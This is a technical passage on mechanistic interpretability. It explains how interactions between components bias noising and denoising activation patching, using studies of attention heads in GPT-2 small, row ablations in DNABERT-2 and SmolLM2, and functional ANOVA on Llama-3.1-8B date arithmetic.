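Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that the two effects differ by exactly an interaction contrast. Write Y(rest, head) for the output, where "rest" is everything that reaches the stream at that point without passing through the head. Then

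noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, altered)

denoising effect = Y(altered, clean) − Y(altered, altered)

and noising minus denoising is the contrast between the head and the rest. The two effects are the same head's effect in two contexts. The table gives averages over 1,000 pairs of prompts for four heads (L9H9 is head 9 in layer 9).

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
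| L9H9 | Copies the correct name to the answer | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| L9H6 | Copies the correct name to the answer | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| L5H5 | Helps detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| L10H7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

L9H9 has the largest effect of all 144 heads under denoising but ranks only 12th under noising. L5H5 does almost nothing on its own, because its output is useful only if other parts also carry information from the clean prompt. L9H6 ranks 2nd in one direction and 142nd in the other, and its average effect changes sign. Patching in only one direction would therefore miss some of these heads. For 22 of the 26 heads that earlier researchers had linked to this task, the denoising effect also varied across prompts by more than its average size.

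### Similar prompts give small interactions

The contrast also equals

interaction = δ_headᵀ · H̄ · δ_rest

where the two δs are the changes in the head's output and in the rest when the altered prompt replaces the clean one. H̄ is the Hessian of the output with respect to the stream, averaged over the parallelogram whose corners are the stream's values in the four runs. It is the many-dimensional form of the earlier result that a contrast is the average mixed second derivative over a square. The functions inside GPT-2 are smooth, so the formula needs none of the smoothing that ReLU networks require.

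If the curvature is roughly constant, halving both changes cuts the interaction to a quarter. Vaidyanathan and colleagues tested part of this by varying only one δ. They moved the patched output of six heads gradually from its clean value to its altered value, and the interaction grew about linearly.

The interaction should therefore be small when the clean and altered prompts are alike. One comparison of noising and denoising used the rank correlation between their rankings of a model's heads, where 1 means the same order.

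| Task | What the altered prompt changes | Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | One word, from singular to plural or back | GPT-2 small | 0.996 |
| Choosing the name | The two names trade places | GPT-2 small | 0.919 |
| Choosing the name | All the names, with none repeated | GPT-2 small | 0.509 |
| Choosing a later year | The year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 small | 0.513 |
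| Choosing the name | All the names, with none repeated | GPT-2 medium | 0.15 |
| Choosing a later year | The year's last two digits become 01 | GPT-2 XL | 0.10 |

The second and third rows have the same model and task, so the drop from 0.919 to 0.509 comes from the choice of altered prompt. High agreement isn't necessarily a good sign. When the names are swapped, one name still repeats, so the baseline already contains the cue and the swap has little effect on the heads that detect repetition. Noising then ranks L5H5 outside the top 26, but ranks it second when all the names change.

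The low correlations are also a little less significant than they look, because most heads have effects close to zero and tiny differences decide their order. Under denoising, for example, the heads ranked 19th and 62nd differ by only 0.02 in the logit difference. The sizes of the interactions, such as −2.281 for L9H9, are better evidence than the rankings.

Benchmarks can miss the problems that interactions between components cause for patching methods. Researchers sometimes test these methods on small transformers compiled from a program, whose inner workings are known. Of 129 such networks, 99 had no measurable interaction for any component. A method that does well on these networks may still fail on a trained model.

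### Two components at a time

To measure how two components interact, researchers switch off each one alone and then both together. Vaidyanathan and colleagues did this for the early MLP layers of GPT-2 small on the task of choosing a later year. For example, the model reads that an event lasted from "1743 to 17" and should continue with a number above 43. They measured the output as the average logit of the later years minus the average logit of the others.

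Removing MLP1 lowered this output by 0.374 and removing MLP2 lowered it by 0.517, a total of 0.891. Removing both lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction is 0.216. Each layer partly makes up for the loss of the other, so testing them separately understates their combined effect.

The 0.216 is extra damage, so it is positive when two parts are redundant. If "present" is the on level, the contrast in the output itself is −0.216. The same paper uses this second convention for a single head and the rest of the network, so redundancy has a negative sign there, as with L9H9.

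Vaidyanathan and colleagues repeated the measurement with two fillers, the layer's average output over the altered prompts and its output on one matching altered prompt:

| Pair | Average output | Output on one altered prompt |
|---|---|---|
| MLP0 and MLP1 | −0.286 | −0.282 |
| MLP0 and MLP2 | −0.391 | −0.429 |
| MLP0 and MLP3 | −0.361 | −0.394 |
| MLP1 and MLP2 | +0.216 | +0.194 |
| MLP1 and MLP3 | −0.039 | −0.057 |
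| MLP2 and MLP3 | +0.134 | +0.087 |

Direct evidence on fillers was hard to find for prompts, but this comparison provides some. The two fillers give the same sign for all six scores. Four of the scores differ in size by about 10% or less between fillers, and the other two differ by a third or more. Both fillers come from the same altered prompts, so filling with zeros might well have changed the scores more.

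A head's interaction with the rest of the network doesn't show which heads it interacts with. The heads that detect repetition and the heads that push towards the wrong name both have positive interactions with the rest of the network, but their pairwise interactions with a third group, which passes on information about the repeated name, have opposite signs in all 44 pairs. Three of the backup heads, which earlier researchers had described as substitutes for the name-copying heads, have negative interactions with the rest of the network, as one would expect of substitutes. But removing the name-copying heads changed the effects of these three heads by at most 0.02.

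Groups of heads can interact more strongly than any pair of heads. Removing the 26 heads linked to the task lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads raised the logit difference by 1.44 with the 26 in place and lowered it by 1.08 without them. Because their effect changes sign, no change of scale could make the two groups' average effects additive.

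### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, July 2026) also studied the name-copying heads and their backups, but replaced their outputs with zeros. The logit difference was 2.57 with the network intact.

| Heads removed | Sum of the separate drops | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name-copying heads | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backup heads | 0.37 | 0.30 |
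| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing all eleven heads does almost twice the damage predicted by adding up the effects of removing each one alone, whereas the effects were about additive for a random set of the same size. If the name-copying heads and the backups are each treated as one player, the interaction between the two groups is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72, slightly more than the whole excess of 0.63. Within each group, the heads are close to additive. Little of this is visible in the intact network, where the backups' direct contribution to the answer is 0.57. When the three name-copying heads were removed, that contribution rose to 1.68, and the logit difference fell only to 2.29.

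Searching every group of heads for such an effect is impossible, so Gong and colleagues start from a set the analyst already suspects. They remove it and measure how much the effect of each remaining head grows. They prove that the change in a head's effect equals the sum of its interactions of every size (Möbius coefficients) with the removed set. Testing 141 candidate heads took 283 runs.

The resulting ranking placed a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for the usual method of removing one head from the intact model. Its success rate was between 94% and 97% for all four fillers tested. However, only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. The score measures the size of a head's effect, not whether the head helps or hurts the answer.

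Some of the interaction between heads could come from rescaling, just as some interactions come purely from the logistic curve. GPT-2 rescales the stream before each component processes it, so removing one head changes the scale of what the others contribute. Gong and colleagues fixed the scaling factors at their original values and repeated the test. The backups kept about 80% of their growth, so rescaling explains only a small part of that growth.

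### Rows of a genomic model

Two parts of a network can interact strongly even if each hardly matters alone. An example comes from DNABERT-2, a model trained to fill in hidden stretches of DNA. In *Structure is not mechanism*, Tzanakakis, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) studied rows of the matrices through which MLP layers write to the residual stream. Each row determines one number in the stream. They chose ten rows with unusually high activations and measured the model's loss, which rises as its predictions get worse, on 256 stretches of the human genome.

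Setting one row to zero raised the loss by 0.0218, and setting another to zero raised it by 0.0064, so each row would seem unimportant if tested alone. Setting both to zero raised the loss by 2.0400. The interaction is therefore 2.0118, about 70 times the sum of the separate effects.

Halving the rows gave an interaction of 0.0528, about 38 times smaller than removing them. With constant curvature it would have been only four times smaller. Most of the interaction therefore appears only when both rows are nearly gone, so the value from removing them is a poor guide to how small changes to them interact.

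To see whether pairs mattered beyond this one case, they changed many combinations of the ten rows, fitted formulas to some of the combinations and tested the formulas on 20 others. The table gives R² on those 20.

| Formula | Rows halved | Rows set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| One fitted effect per row | 0.517 | 0.581 |
| The same, plus all 45 pair terms | 0.888 | 0.790 |

The test used only twenty combinations, but the pair terms also reduced the average error in all 100 other splits of the data. The pair measured directly had the largest of the 45 coefficients at both strengths. With the rows set to zero, the pair formula still leaves 21% of the variance unexplained. Because the sequences and hidden positions were fixed, this must come from larger groups of rows or from poorly estimated coefficients, not from sampling noise.

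Tzanakakis and colleagues found that in SmolLM2-1.7B, an ordinary text model, the sign of the interaction differs between pairs in the same layer. The table gives the increase in loss relative to the intact model.

| Rows removed | Sum of the separate increases | Increase when removed together | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 227 and 161 | 986.1% | 866.6% | −119.5 |
| 227 and 749 | 701.1% | 772.9% | +71.8 |
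| 161 and 749 | 289.4% | 2.1% | −287.3 |

Removing row 161 alone raises the loss by 287.2%, and removing row 749 alone raises it by 2.2%. Removing both leaves the model almost intact, so removing row 749 cancels nearly all the damage from removing row 161. A bug that failed to restore the weights between runs could produce the same pattern, but repeating the measurements with separate code gave identical values. The first interaction may be partly a ceiling effect, because removing row 227 alone already makes the loss eight times as large. These cases are presented as proof that such interactions exist, with no claim about how common they are.

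### Functional ANOVA inside a language model

The remaining study again uses parts of the prompt as players, but measures the output inside the network. In *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B sentences about the dates of a conference. For example, a conference runs between January 13 and March 13, the same length of time as between May 13 and a month the model must supply (July). They varied the three given months, A, B and C, independently, which gives 12³ = 1,728 prompts for each version of the wording.

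At every layer, they applied functional ANOVA to the last token's activation. The activation is a list of numbers, so each term is also a list, but the averaging and subtracting work as usual. This gives a mean, three main effects, three pair terms and one three-way term. They then subtracted one term from the activation at one layer, ran the rest of the network, and checked whether the correct month was among its three most likely answers. For the unmodified model, it was 85.4% of the time, and chance is 25%.

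| Term deleted | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| A and B | Largest drop at layers 15 to 17 |
| A, B and C | Sharp drop after layer 17 |
| B and C | Little change at any layer |
| C and A | Little change at any layer |

The timing fits the task, because the network has to work out the gap between A and B before it can add that gap to C. A correct answer is a pure three-way interaction, since knowing any two of the months leaves all twelve answers equally likely. Deleting the A-B term at layer 15 also prevented the three-way term from growing as it normally does at layer 18, which is good evidence that the network builds the three-way term from the A-B term.

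In the opposite test, only the mean and one term were kept. Keeping the A-B term preserved accuracy until about layer 17. After that, keeping the three-way term worked, and gave better accuracy than the unmodified model. This suggests that some of the other terms interfere with the answer in the late layers, but it isn't a practical way to get better answers, because calculating the term requires running all the prompts first. The order of events was the same in seven models with 3 to 24 billion parameters, and for weekdays and musical notes as well as months.

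The deletions show that the network hardly relies on the B-C and C-A terms, although in the middle layers each varied systematically with the gap between its two months. A researcher who looked only at activations could easily have concluded that the network depends on them. An interaction measured inside a network therefore needs a test of whether it changes the output.

### From parts to decisions

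An interaction between two parts doesn't imply an interaction between two cues, or the reverse. Take two small networks, each with two heads that compute the same thing from two on/off cues:

| What each head computes | How the network combines the heads | Contrast between the cues | Contrast between the heads (both cues on) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | Takes the larger | 0 | −2 |
| x₁ · x₂ | Adds them | 2 | 0 |

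In the first network, the two heads are backups for each other, so removing one changes nothing and removing both removes the whole output, yet the cues are additive for every user. In the second network, each head contributes half of the output regardless of the other, yet the cues have an effect only together. An engineer who found the redundancy in the first network would learn something important about what happens if a head fails, but nothing about how two elements of a prompt combine.

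A researcher can connect the two levels by measuring the contrast between the cues twice, once with the network intact and once with a component switched off. In the second network, switching off one head lowers the contrast from 2 to 1, so that head accounts for half of the interaction. In the first network, the contrast is zero with or without the head.

Measuring how activation patching changes the contrast takes eight cells instead of four. If the output is a logit, eight runs per question are enough. If it is a sampled yes-or-no decision, the change in the contrast has a standard error of √2/√N with N runs per cell. At 100 runs per cell, that is about 14 percentage points, compared with 10 for the contrast itself. Patching also requires access to the network's internals, so outside researchers can use it on open models but not on Gemini or GPT-5.
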